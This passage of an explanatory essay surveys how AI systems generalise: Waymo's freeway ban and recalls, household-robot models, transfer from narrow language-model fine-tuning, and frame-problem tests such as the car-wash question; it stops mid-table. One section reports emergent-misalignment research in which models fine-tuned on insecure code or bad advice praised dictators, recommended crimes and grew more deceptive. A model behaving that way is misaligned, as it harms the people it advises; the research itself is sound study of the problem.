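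California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles found that the danger remained despite Waymo's earlier corrections. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets. The state will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that it has corrected the underlying problems, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo recalled the software in all 4,488 of its cars, but by 30 November it had no permanent fix and was keeping the cars off freeways as a temporary measure.

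The software failed to detect that a lane was closed, but it is not yet clear why. The June update may have covered too few kinds of closure, or the autumn incidents may have had a new cause. The counts also don't show whether the update made errors less frequent, because that depends on how many closures the cars passed without trouble.

Another of Waymo's fixes is in doubt. In December 2025 the company recalled software that let cars set off again while a school bus had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that all the affected cars had received an update. But Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that regulators are investigating further violations, most of which happened after the update. Similarly, KataGo lost to one version of the ring attack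 after its developers had trained it on another.

Sometimes a company can only restrict where and when its cars drive. According to NHTSA, Waymo found that its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, so it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a remedy. Such restrictions can prevent accidents, but they don't make the software better at recognising a flood.

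Waymo's second recall in November followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal reports that Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

This error resembles those of the Uber and Cruise cars. An officer's signal still applies when the officer is briefly out of sight, just as the pedestrian in the Uber case was still crossing when the software changed her label, and the pedestrian in the Cruise case was still nearby when she disappeared under the bumper. All three are practical cases of the common-sense law of inertia, which a car needs to apply to people and instructions as well as to the road.

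### How a safer average can include strange failures

Waymo's overall safety record is nevertheless very good. By its own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Rivers cites another company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

These figures are compatible with the failures because the average depends mostly on common situations. Suppose that 98% of human drivers' injury crashes happen in ordinary traffic and 2% in rare situations such as unusual road closures. Now suppose a driverless car has only a tenth as many crashes as people in ordinary traffic, but four times as many in the rare situations. Compared with people, its total number of injury crashes is

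> 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 4 = 0.178

This car has 82% fewer crashes than a human driver overall, even though it is four times as dangerous in the rare situations. The 98% and 2% split is invented, and Waymo's results don't show the real one. The example shows only that a car can have a low crash total and still have a serious weakness.

A record of injury crashes also leaves out many of the failures described above, so they may not change the 82% figure even though they matter. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries when its cars entered closed freeway lanes. Cars that block a street in a power cut may not cause a crash either, but they can delay an ambulance.

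A very rare type of accident may be missing from the record by luck. If it happens once every 500 million miles on average, the chance of seeing none in 270 million miles is e^(−270/500), or about 58%. The record also doesn't directly measure how the cars will do in a new city, in worse weather or after a software change.

Driverless cars that run the same software can also make the same mistakes. A gap in Waymo's software may exist in thousands of cars, which is how seven could enter closed lanes on the same day. A successful correction, though, reaches all of them within weeks. Among human drivers, one person's distraction or extra training affects only that person's driving.

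The average safety record is more useful to a passenger choosing between a Waymo car and an average driver on a familiar route, but an engineer deciding whether to allow the cars on a new kind of road needs to know about the failures. According to Koopman's account, Cruise's chief executive confused these two uses after the 2023 crash, when he justified keeping the fleet on the road by calling the crash extremely rare and pointing to the company's overall record. The other cars still had the same fault, and a good record did not make it safe to leave the fault unfixed.

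### Robots in unfamiliar homes

A household robot has to handle a greater variety of objects than a car does, and no company can map every kitchen drawer in advance. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on pictures and text from the internet, then fine-tune it on recordings of robots at work. They hope the model's general knowledge will help with objects and rooms missing from those recordings.

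The robotics company Physical Intelligence tested this in 2025 with a model called pi-0.5. The model controlled two-armed robots on wheels as they did chores such as putting dishes in the sink, collecting laundry and making a bed. The training data included about 400 hours of such robots working in around 100 homes. It also included recordings of other types of robot, pictures and text from the web, and examples of people talking a robot through a chore step by step.

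The researchers then took the robots to homes that were not in the training data. There, pi-0.5 could carry out chores lasting 10 to 15 minutes, such as tidying a kitchen or bedroom, though not reliably. To find out how much variety it needed, they trained versions on data from 3 to 104 locations. Performance in new homes generally rose with the number of locations.

The model trained on 104 other locations did about as well as a comparison model trained on data from the test homes. This suggests that most of its remaining failures came from the difficulty of the chores rather than the unfamiliarity of the homes. The performance gap between old and new levels in CoinRun closed in a similar way.

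When the researchers left out recordings from other robots, pi-0.5 also did considerably worse, even though those robots had different bodies or did different jobs. Leaving out the web data made less difference to the familiar chores, but it made the model worse at following instructions about kinds of objects missing from the robot data.

The robot still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cupboards that were physically hard to open. Sometimes it repeatedly opened and closed a drawer while putting things away. The homes were new to it, but it had practised these kinds of chores, so the experiment is not evidence that pi-0.5 could learn an entirely different job.

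### When small changes defeat a robot

Two other studies from 2025 found much worse generalisation. Both started from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects such as bowls and bottles. Models trained on demonstrations of these tasks often succeed more than 90% of the time. But the standard test uses the same tasks and nearly the same scenes as training, so it mostly measures in-distribution performance.

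*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed one aspect of the tasks at a time: the object layout, the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the instruction's wording, the lighting, the background or the image noise. Modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position could reduce the success rate from 95% to below 30%.

Rewording the instruction did surprisingly little harm. Further tests showed that the models often ignored the instruction completely. In many LIBERO tasks the scene alone is enough to identify the right action, so a model can score well in training without using the words. This is another shortcut, and it makes the models look robust to rewording because they have not learned to use the instruction.

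*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, their starting positions, the instruction and the surroundings. Models that scored above 90% on the standard test fell to 0% in its hardest conditions. Some kept making the same grasping movement after the researchers replaced the target with an irrelevant object. Others kept making the same movements when the instruction was meaningless text. They had apparently memorised movements that suited the training scenes.

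These scores are consistent with the results for pi-0.5 because the training was very different. Across 100 homes, drawers are at different heights, counters are different colours and dishes are in different places, so a robot that repeats a memorised movement often fails. A model trained on a few fixed LIBERO scenes can succeed with memorised movements, without first locating the object. *LIBERO-Plus* reports that adding demonstrations with varied cameras, layouts and lighting to a model's training made it much more robust to those changes.

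## How far does narrow training of a language model carry over to other tasks?

An agent trained from scratch on one game can do only what it learned from that game, but a language model can translate, write code and answer questions about history before its narrow training begins. That training may therefore teach the model something new, but it may also bring out or weaken an ability the model already had.

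This breadth comes from a single objective, predicting the next fragment of text. A model has to calculate to predict the last line of a worked sum, and translate to predict the next line of a bilingual phrasebook. How much it learns this way depends on how varied the text is. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls that the early model GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of fiction and did not generalise well. GPT-2 was trained on a much wider range of web pages, and could roughly continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices that it had never seen.

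Developers then train the model further, mostly with worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) or with reinforcement learning, in which a checker rewards good answers.

Some of the improvement from this later training comes from abilities the model already had. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Chat requests contain little mathematics, so the training probably made existing skills easier to use.

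### Changing the rules of a card game

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that reads text and pictures. In one task, the model had to write an equation that used the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt always included the rule.

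Under the training rule, a queen counts as 10, so a queen, a 5, a 6 and a 3 add up to 24 (10 + 5 + 6 + 3). Under the new rule, the queen counts as 12 and the same sum gives 26, but 12 × (5 + 3 − 6) = 24. A model can find this solution if it can do arithmetic and reads the rule, but not if it has memorised that a queen is worth 10.

In the other task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north", then had to use "left" and "right" instead. The researchers also changed the appearance of both tasks by switching from black card suits to red ones and from New York to other cities.

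Both methods used the same amount of computing power and started from the same model, which had already received some supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage success rates on the changed tasks. For navigation with new direction words, success is measured by correct steps, not completed routes.

| Change | Starting model | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
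| Card values, cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, cards shown as pictures | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Direction words, streets described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Direction words, streets shown as pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Colour of the suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

On every changed task, supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's performance and reinforcement learning raised it. The fine-tuned model's drop from 80.8% to 1.3% suggests that it kept using compass directions when it should have used "left" and "right".

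The result supports reinforcement learning less strongly than the paper's title suggests. Even the better model failed 85% of hands under the new card values. Much of its improvement depended on feedback from a checker and a chance to try again. Its score under the new rule rose by 6 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only half a point with one. Reinforcement learning also needed some supervised fine-tuning first, because the original model's output was so rambling that the checker could not find an answer to reward. After too much fine-tuning, however, reinforcement learning could not restore the lost ability.

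Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blame much of the failure of supervised fine-tuning on instructions that never change. If a queen is worth 10 in every example, a model can ignore the instruction that gives its value, just as the LIBERO robots ignored their instructions. When they varied the instructions in training, fine-tuned models performed well with new ones. When they also added worked reasoning, the models matched or beat reinforcement learning on harder problems too. But fixed instructions can't fully explain the difference Chu and colleagues found, because their reinforcement learning model also trained on only one rule.

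### From mathematics to other subjects

The card game tests a changed version of the same task, whereas Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested transfer to different tasks. They first examined more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics and found that many were no better, or were worse, at other tasks. Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently did better outside mathematics than those trained on worked solutions.

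These models differed in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to reproduce solutions written by a larger model, and another received a reward for each correct final answer. The table shows some of their scores:

| Test | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
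|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Recognising invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies improved at mathematics, science and planning. The fine-tuned copy became worse at programming and much worse at following instructions, while the other copy improved or held steady on every test in the table.

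Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's choice of words much less than supervised fine-tuning did. Reinforcement learning mostly affected logical words such as "but" and "so", whereas supervised fine-tuning changed many kinds of words, including some with no bearing on the problem. This makes sense, since training a model on its own answers should change its style less than training it to copy another model.

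In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same mathematics data and got more mixed results. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base again, along with Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Reinforcement learning had opposite effects on the two models in tests of planning and software tool use. Qwen's planning score rose from 54.3% to 66.1%, while Gemma's fell from 69.3% to 65.0%. On tool use, Qwen fell from 30.9% to 22.7% and Gemma rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. Qwen also became worse at following exact instructions, though it had improved slightly at this in the earlier experiment.

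The two studies also report different planning test scores for Qwen3-14B-Base before narrow training, 10.7% in the first and 54.3% in the second. Most of that difference must come from how the researchers posed or marked the questions. Much of the 55-point gain in planning that Huan and colleagues measured may therefore come from a model learning to answer in the expected form rather than learning to plan.

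### Why training can help one task and harm another

Cheng and colleagues explain their mixed results with a simple mathematical model. It treats an answer as two choices: the language model first picks a strategy, such as working through every case, and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning changes how often the model picks each strategy. Let π₀ be the original model's probabilities for a new question, S the strategies that training favours for questions like it, and M the strategies that actually work. In the idealised limit, the chance of picking a strategy that works becomes

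> π₀(S and M) / π₀(S)

For example, suppose the original model picks strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. If mathematics training favours A and B, the trained model never picks C, and it picks A 62.5% of the time (0.5 / 0.8). It therefore does better on tasks that require A, but always fails tasks that require C, which the original model got right 20% of the time.

Supervised fine-tuning is riskier in this account because it favours only the strategies in the worked examples. If those examples all used A, the model would lose B too, even though B also works on mathematics.

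The researchers compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning, using 16 answers per question from each version. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theory suggests. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear among the original model's 16 answers, but 16 answers are too few to tell whether these strategies were new or only rare before training.

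Training can also make a model more accurate while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. On a 2024 mathematics competition, training raised Qwen's success on a single attempt from 16% to 33%. With 1,024 attempts per problem, however, the original model solved 90% of the problems and the trained one 83%. On a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, training raised both the single-attempt success rate and the share of problems solved over many attempts.

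### Was the comparison fair to supervised fine-tuning?

The results so far favour reinforcement learning, but *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the studies behind them used very different conditions. Chu and colleagues, for example, did not train on long worked reasoning, and Huan and colleagues trained only briefly.

The amount of data often differed too. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that a model in reinforcement learning typically learns from several of its own attempts at each problem, while a fine-tuned model may see only one solution. They trained Qwen models on mathematics and tested them on 12 other kinds of reasoning. With one correct solution per problem, supervised fine-tuning transferred less well than reinforcement learning. With about 39,000 correct solutions, the number reinforcement learning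 had used, it transferred nearly as well. Adding 98,000 incorrect attempts removed the remaining difference, perhaps because many of them contained useful steps.

The best fine-tuned model did better than the one trained by reinforcement learning. But 90% of the worked solutions it was trained on came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so this is not evidence that developers can do without reinforcement learning. The result suggests that the choice of examples matters as much as the training method. Hou and colleagues found that larger sets of examples included more of the rarer ways of solving a problem, and that these helped on other subjects. More varied levels helped the CoinRun agents for a similar reason.

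### Does training on code carry over?

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, October 2026) provides some of the best evidence of useful transfer. The experiment used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a large open model, on 1,700 programming tasks. The reward was the share of requested features that worked, so a model that satisfied 3 of 12 checks earned 0.25. On tasks with existing software to protect, the model earned nothing if it broke a feature that had worked before.

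The trained model improved on all six outside benchmarks. Its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing programs, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. On SWE-Marathon, whose projects can take hours, it completed five of 20 tasks, up from one. Four of the benchmarks came out after the researchers had collected their training tasks, and two used a harness the model had not trained with.

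The original model often nearly succeeded. In DeepSWE, its typical failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. On tasks that only the trained model solved, it was more careful than the original to implement every requirement and check its work against the request. This suggests that training improved the model's working habits more than its knowledge of programming.

All six benchmarks involve coding, though, and the researchers' company, Surge AI, built the training tasks. Mehta and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment of their own in which the training differed more from the test. Training a model on office work, with no software engineering, raised its score on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%.

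Training on mathematics carries over to code better than training on code carries over to mathematics. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to pick the best of several answers. Training on mathematics made them better at picking code, but training on code helped little with mathematics. In *Falcon-H1R* (2026), a model trained only on code scored 70.8 on code and 79.2 on mathematics, while one trained only on mathematics scored 68.6 on code and 83.1 on mathematics. The mathematics model was 2.2 points behind on code, while the code model was 3.9 points behind on mathematics.

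Narrow training has also hurt performance on other tasks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for trained models on other subjects. Training on SQL, a language for querying databases, lowered this minimum for mathematics by 4 points, while training on mathematics raised it for every other subject tested. In *Gym-V* (2026), models trained on geometry puzzles became worse at some other visual puzzles. In the worst cases, this happened because the model had learned a default strategy that was wrong for the new task.

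Transfer can also depend on what the model has to do during training. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained on mathematical proofs with the help of textbooks. The models that learned to look things up themselves also improved at finding information and applying unfamiliar material outside mathematics. Those given fixed textbook passages did worse than the original model at finding information. All the trained models became worse at carrying out set procedures.

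### How insecure code led to harmful advice

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found a more alarming form of transfer when they fine-tuned language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on about 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards the models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* later published the work.

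According to the summary in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), the models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is probably the better guide to how common the problem was. Another language model marked the answers, and it counted an answer as misaligned only if it was both harmful and coherent.

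In a control experiment, the training data contained the same insecure code, but the user requested it for a computer security class. The harmful answers to other questions largely disappeared. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code did not produce them either. So neither insecure code alone nor extra training on code was enough to cause the effect.

The leading explanation is that the model learns to write as a different kind of character. Internet text comes from all sorts of people, so a model has to track what sort of person is writing to predict it well. Someone who answers an ordinary request with insecure code is either careless or malicious. The model can fit such examples by writing more like that person, which also changes what it writes about money or politics. A helpful person might well supply insecure code for a class, so the control examples don't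 push the model towards a malicious character.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found evidence that narrow training carries over to other tasks. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers had a similar effect, even though nobody gave it bad answers to copy.

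The researchers then used a tool that splits a network's activity into about two million features, and looked for features that had become more active. One, which they called the "toxic persona", had a particularly strong influence. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give harmful answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of similar features in four open models. Among a million web documents, the closest matches to these features were often stories about villains and domination.

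Nadaf tested the explanation another way, by blocking activity linked to reckless characters throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data, so the blocking may have interfered with more than the character. In the same model, training on insecure code written for a class led to at least as many harmful answers as training on ordinary insecure code, which the explanation does not predict.

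Other results also raise doubts. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports about 5% misaligned answers after training on harmless preferences, such as aesthetic ones, which don't obviously suggest a malicious author. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models and found that some were much more susceptible than others, with no clear link to size. Deception increased fairly consistently, but other changes varied.

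It is also unclear how easily developers can reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues removed it with about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reported a similarly quick recovery, but traced much of it to differences in the length of the training answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could make the models misaligned again.

Together with the card game, these experiments show that how far narrow training carries over doesn't depend on how similar the tasks are. Arithmetic learned through supervised fine-tuning with queens worth 10 did not carry over to queens worth 12, but supervised fine-tuning on insecure code changed a model's financial advice. That model could already write like a malicious person, and a small amount of training was enough to bring this out. A developer who tests only the intended skill could miss such a change.

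### Sutskever's argument

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks poor generalisation is a basic weakness of current models. In November 2025, in Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

He began with the puzzle of why models do very well on difficult tests but make basic mistakes in practical use. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

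Sutskever suggested that the choice of training tasks could explain this. Developers can use nearly all the text they have for text prediction, but they have to decide which tasks to build for reinforcement learning. Because they want good benchmark scores when they release a model, they may build tasks that resemble the benchmarks, perhaps without meaning to. This would matter little if models generalised well, because practice on those tasks would improve performance on other tasks too, but if they generalise poorly, scores can rise much faster than usefulness.

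Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He thinks that models are like the first student, only more so.

Evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so easily, but it can hardly have prepared them for mathematics or programming. Sutskever concluded that people probably have a better general method of learning. He said he had ideas about what it might be but could not discuss them.

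The experiments above confirm part of this argument, that gains in one subject often fail to reach another and that a higher training score can hide a loss elsewhere. They do not measure how much developers design training around benchmarks. The coding results of Mehta and colleagues are partial evidence against the idea that such training improves only scores, because most of the benchmarks did not exist when the researchers collected their tasks. But those tasks had the same general format as established coding benchmarks, so the experiment did not test very different work.

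In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said he expects reinforcement learning to repeat the history of text prediction. He said GPT-1 generalised badly because it was trained on a narrow range of text, and that broader text helped GPT-2 do better. Reinforcement learning began with narrow tasks such as mathematics competitions and is now expanding to many others. He said the aim is to cover enough skills for the model to generalise, without teaching every skill separately.

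Amodei agreed that models need far more data than people and called this a puzzle, but he doubts that it matters much in practice. A person starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while a model starts from random numbers, so its training also has to supply some of what evolution gave the person. Once trained, a model can also learn from material in its prompt without changing its weights.

Amodei and Sutskever disagree less about the weakness of today's models than about how to fix it. If Amodei is right, broader training will make the weakness unimportant. Sutskever thinks something more fundamental is missing. Patel asked Amodei why companies build special training tasks to teach models particular office programs if models can already learn on the job. Amodei answered that the tasks are meant to add variety, not to teach those particular programs. His answer would be more convincing if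 experiments showed that training on one set of programs helps a model learn an unrelated one faster.

Another reply is that when a model proves a theorem nobody had proved before, it cannot have copied the proof from its training data, so its ability must extend beyond the examples it has seen.

Such a proof is not evidence that narrow training in mathematics improves other abilities. To show that, researchers would have to test the same model on another subject, with and without the mathematics training, as Huan and colleagues did on a small scale. The proof also doesn't show how much practice the model needed. That amount is central to Sutskever's comparison with people, in which the first of his two students also became very good, but only after 10,000 hours of practice.

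Failed attempts also matter less in mathematics than in most tasks, because a computer can check proofs and one correct proof is enough. Someone who asks a model for everyday advice usually gets one answer and has no such checker. A model could therefore prove a new theorem and still overlook an unstated fact that makes its advice useless.

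## Do language models notice what matters when nobody mentions it?

Researchers have turned both versions of the frame problem into tests for language models. To test the logical version, they describe a small world and a series of actions, then ask what is true at the end. To test the relevance version, they usually ask an everyday question with a hidden constraint, an unstated fact that rules out the obvious answer.

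### What is true after a series of actions?

Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024), in *ActionReasoningBench*, used eight simple worlds from planning competitions, in which robots stack blocks or trucks deliver crates. A model reads the rules, the starting state and up to 19 actions. It then answers questions about the result, such as what is now true of a particular ball. The properties in these worlds are of three kinds:

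- *Static properties* never change. Two places stay connected whatever the robot does.
- *Base properties* change as a direct result of an action. A robot is holding a ball after picking it up.
- *Derived properties* depend on other properties. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it, and "stable" if it is clear and on the table. Putting another block on it makes it unstable, although the rule for stacking doesn't mention stability.

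GPT-4o and two Llama models handled direct effects about equally well after 1, 10 or 19 actions, but their accuracy on static properties fell as the sequences got longer. This drop probably has a different cause from the logical frame problem, though the two look similar. A language model needs no frame axiom to assume that two places are still connected after a robot picks up a ball, but it may overlook a fact that appeared once in a long prompt and that no action mentions again.

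The models had more trouble with derived properties. When asked to list what was true, GPT-4o answered none of these questions correctly, and the early reasoning model o1-preview got 18.4% right. The published margins of error imply a sample of only 38 questions, of which o1-preview answered seven correctly. Both models scored much higher on true-or-false questions, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o got 81% right after one action and 57% after 19, while o1-preview got 86% and 71%.

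GPT-4o often left the derived properties out of its lists, even though the prompt defined them. Handa and colleagues had added these properties to well-known published worlds, and they suspect that GPT-4o repeated the effects it had memorised from the original versions. If so, it failed much like the card-playing model that kept counting a queen as 10 after the rule had changed.

One remedy is to work through the actions one at a time. In *ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025), a model writes out the state of every object after each action, and the next step starts from that list. This is close to the old STRIPS method, except that a language model edits the list. The model also gets worked examples and a description of the rules. On questions about the whole state of one world, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 76% to 100%. But in another world, GPT-4o's accuracy on such questions fell from 80% to 53%,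 and the smaller GPT-4o mini often did worse with the method, perhaps because a mistake in one list carries over to all the later ones.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a related task. Each model received the complete records of a simulated system, such as one for managing a mutual fund, along with a command and the code that carries it out. The model had to list every change the command would make to the records. When the command changed nothing, the models were right 97% to 100% of the time. When it changed something, accuracy fell sharply. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, was right in 22% of cases with one or two changes, 8.5% with three to six and 4% with seven to twelve.

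These models failed to work out what changes, whereas the logical frame problem is about working out what stays the same. The test's format handles what stays the same, because anything the model doesn't list keeps its old value. The scoring is also strict, since one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong. A model that got each value right 70% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Some values, such as the exact time the command ran, may be impossible to work out from the prompt. The models' extended reasoning was also switched off in the main comparison.

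The way language models track objects may make it easy for them to leave unaffected facts unchanged. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, examined the internal activity of models reading about objects that someone puts down, removes or moves. The models gathered the relevant changes all at once, when the question made clear what was relevant, instead of updating a picture of the world after each action. A system that works this way does not need to carry every unaffected fact forward through every step. But its shortcuts can fail. The models marked a removed object as gone in general, and Tang and colleagues correctly predicted several kinds of error from this.

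### Sorting facts on the way to a library

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to test the relevance problem directly. The prompt casts the model as a city guide and lists ten facts about the city. These include an old café, a broken-down car on the street, a park full of mimosa in bloom, a shopping mall giving away ice cream, delayed trains, and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment. A visitor wants to go to the library. The model has to explain which facts affect the route and which it can ignore, then suggest a route.

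The prompt then adds that the path near the café is closed and that the visitor wants to take a train to a museum after the library. The train delays are now relevant, although they didn't affect the walk to the library.

Oka ran the prompt five times on each of 13 models, and ChatGPT-4o marked the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average, 53.6. ChatGPT-4o itself scored 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. No small open model averaged more than 28. Oka concluded that some models may be acquiring the abilities needed to deal with the frame problem.

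The test leaves out the hardest part of that problem, because the models are asked outright which facts matter. Dennett's third robot, which examined every implication before ignoring it, could have passed, since there are only ten facts to check and somebody has already picked them out of everything that is true of a city. The marking is also open to doubt. The prompt includes no map, so no route is demonstrably right, and one of the tested models was the judge, though the models' names were hidden from it.

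### Should I walk or drive?

In February 2026, a question spread across social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? You have to drive because the car must be there, but the question doesn't mention this. In the original post, all four chatbots recommended walking.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to many more models, asking each to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Wunderlich works for Opper, a company that sells access to other companies' models. On a single attempt, 11 of the 53 chose "drive". Over ten attempts each, only five chose it every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, and 33 models were never right.

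The usual explanation for "walk" was that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic car wash might require driving the car in, but still chose "walk". Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking there and then driving the car through the wash, although the car would still be at home.

A model could also get the right answer by luck. Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" on the first attempt, on the grounds that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the ten later attempts, it gave much the same reasoning but answered "walk" every time.

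Many people defended the models by saying that humans would fail too, so Opper had Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback, give 10,000 people the same two options. 71.5% chose "drive". Quite a few of the others probably did fall for the question. Some may have tapped a button without reading properly, but for this to explain all the wrong answers, 57% of the respondents would have had to answer at random. Seven of the 53 models did better than this group over ten attempts.

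### A right answer can come from the wrong rule

A single question can't show how common such failures are. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on HOB, a set of 500 prompts they wrote with several kinds of hidden constraint. In some, as in the car wash question, an object has to be at the destination. In others, the chosen tool can't do the job, or the shop doesn't offer the service. The models correctly answered 84% of the prompts in which a constraint applied. They scored 62% when an object had to be present and between 82% and 93% on the other kinds of constraint. Across 19 scenarios written in three versions, accuracy fell from 84% with a weak misleading detail to 76% with a medium one and 70% with a strong one.

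Li and colleagues themselves point out a basic flaw in these scores. A model may answer "drive" because the car has to be there, or because it defaults to the cautious option when choosing between walking and driving. Separating these explanations requires a matching question without the constraint. For example, if the person is only going to the car wash to buy a gift card, walking is fine. A model whose answer depends on the purpose of the trip will switch to "walk", while one that always defaults to the cautious option will still answer "drive".

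Li and colleagues built a second collection, CORE-100, from 100 such pairs. The two versions of a question differ by as little as one word. In one pair, replacing "couch" with "lamp" removes the constraint, because the couch is too heavy to carry and the lamp is not. Every question offers two actions. One is right if the constraint applies, like driving to the car wash, and the other is the tempting alternative. For each model, the researchers measured two proportions:

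- p_A is how often the model chooses the action that fits the constraint when the constraint applies. This is ordinary accuracy.
- p_R is how often it chooses that same action after the constraint has been removed, when it is the wrong choice.

From these they calculated selectivity, S, and a balanced accuracy that gives equal weight to both versions:

> S = p_A − p_R
>
> balanced accuracy = ½ [p_A + (1 − p_R)] = (1 + S) / 2

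A model that always chooses "drive" has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1. Its ordinary accuracy is perfect, but S is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as for tossing a coin. Claude Opus 4.6 had p_A = 1.00 and p_R = 0.18, so

> S = 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82
>
> balanced accuracy = (1 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.91

Ordinary accuracy therefore overstates its performance by 0.09. In general, the overstatement is half the difference between the two error rates, ½ [p_R − (1 − p_A)]. Ordinary accuracy overstates the performance of any model that applies absent constraints more often than it misses real ones, as all ten models in the test did.

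| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
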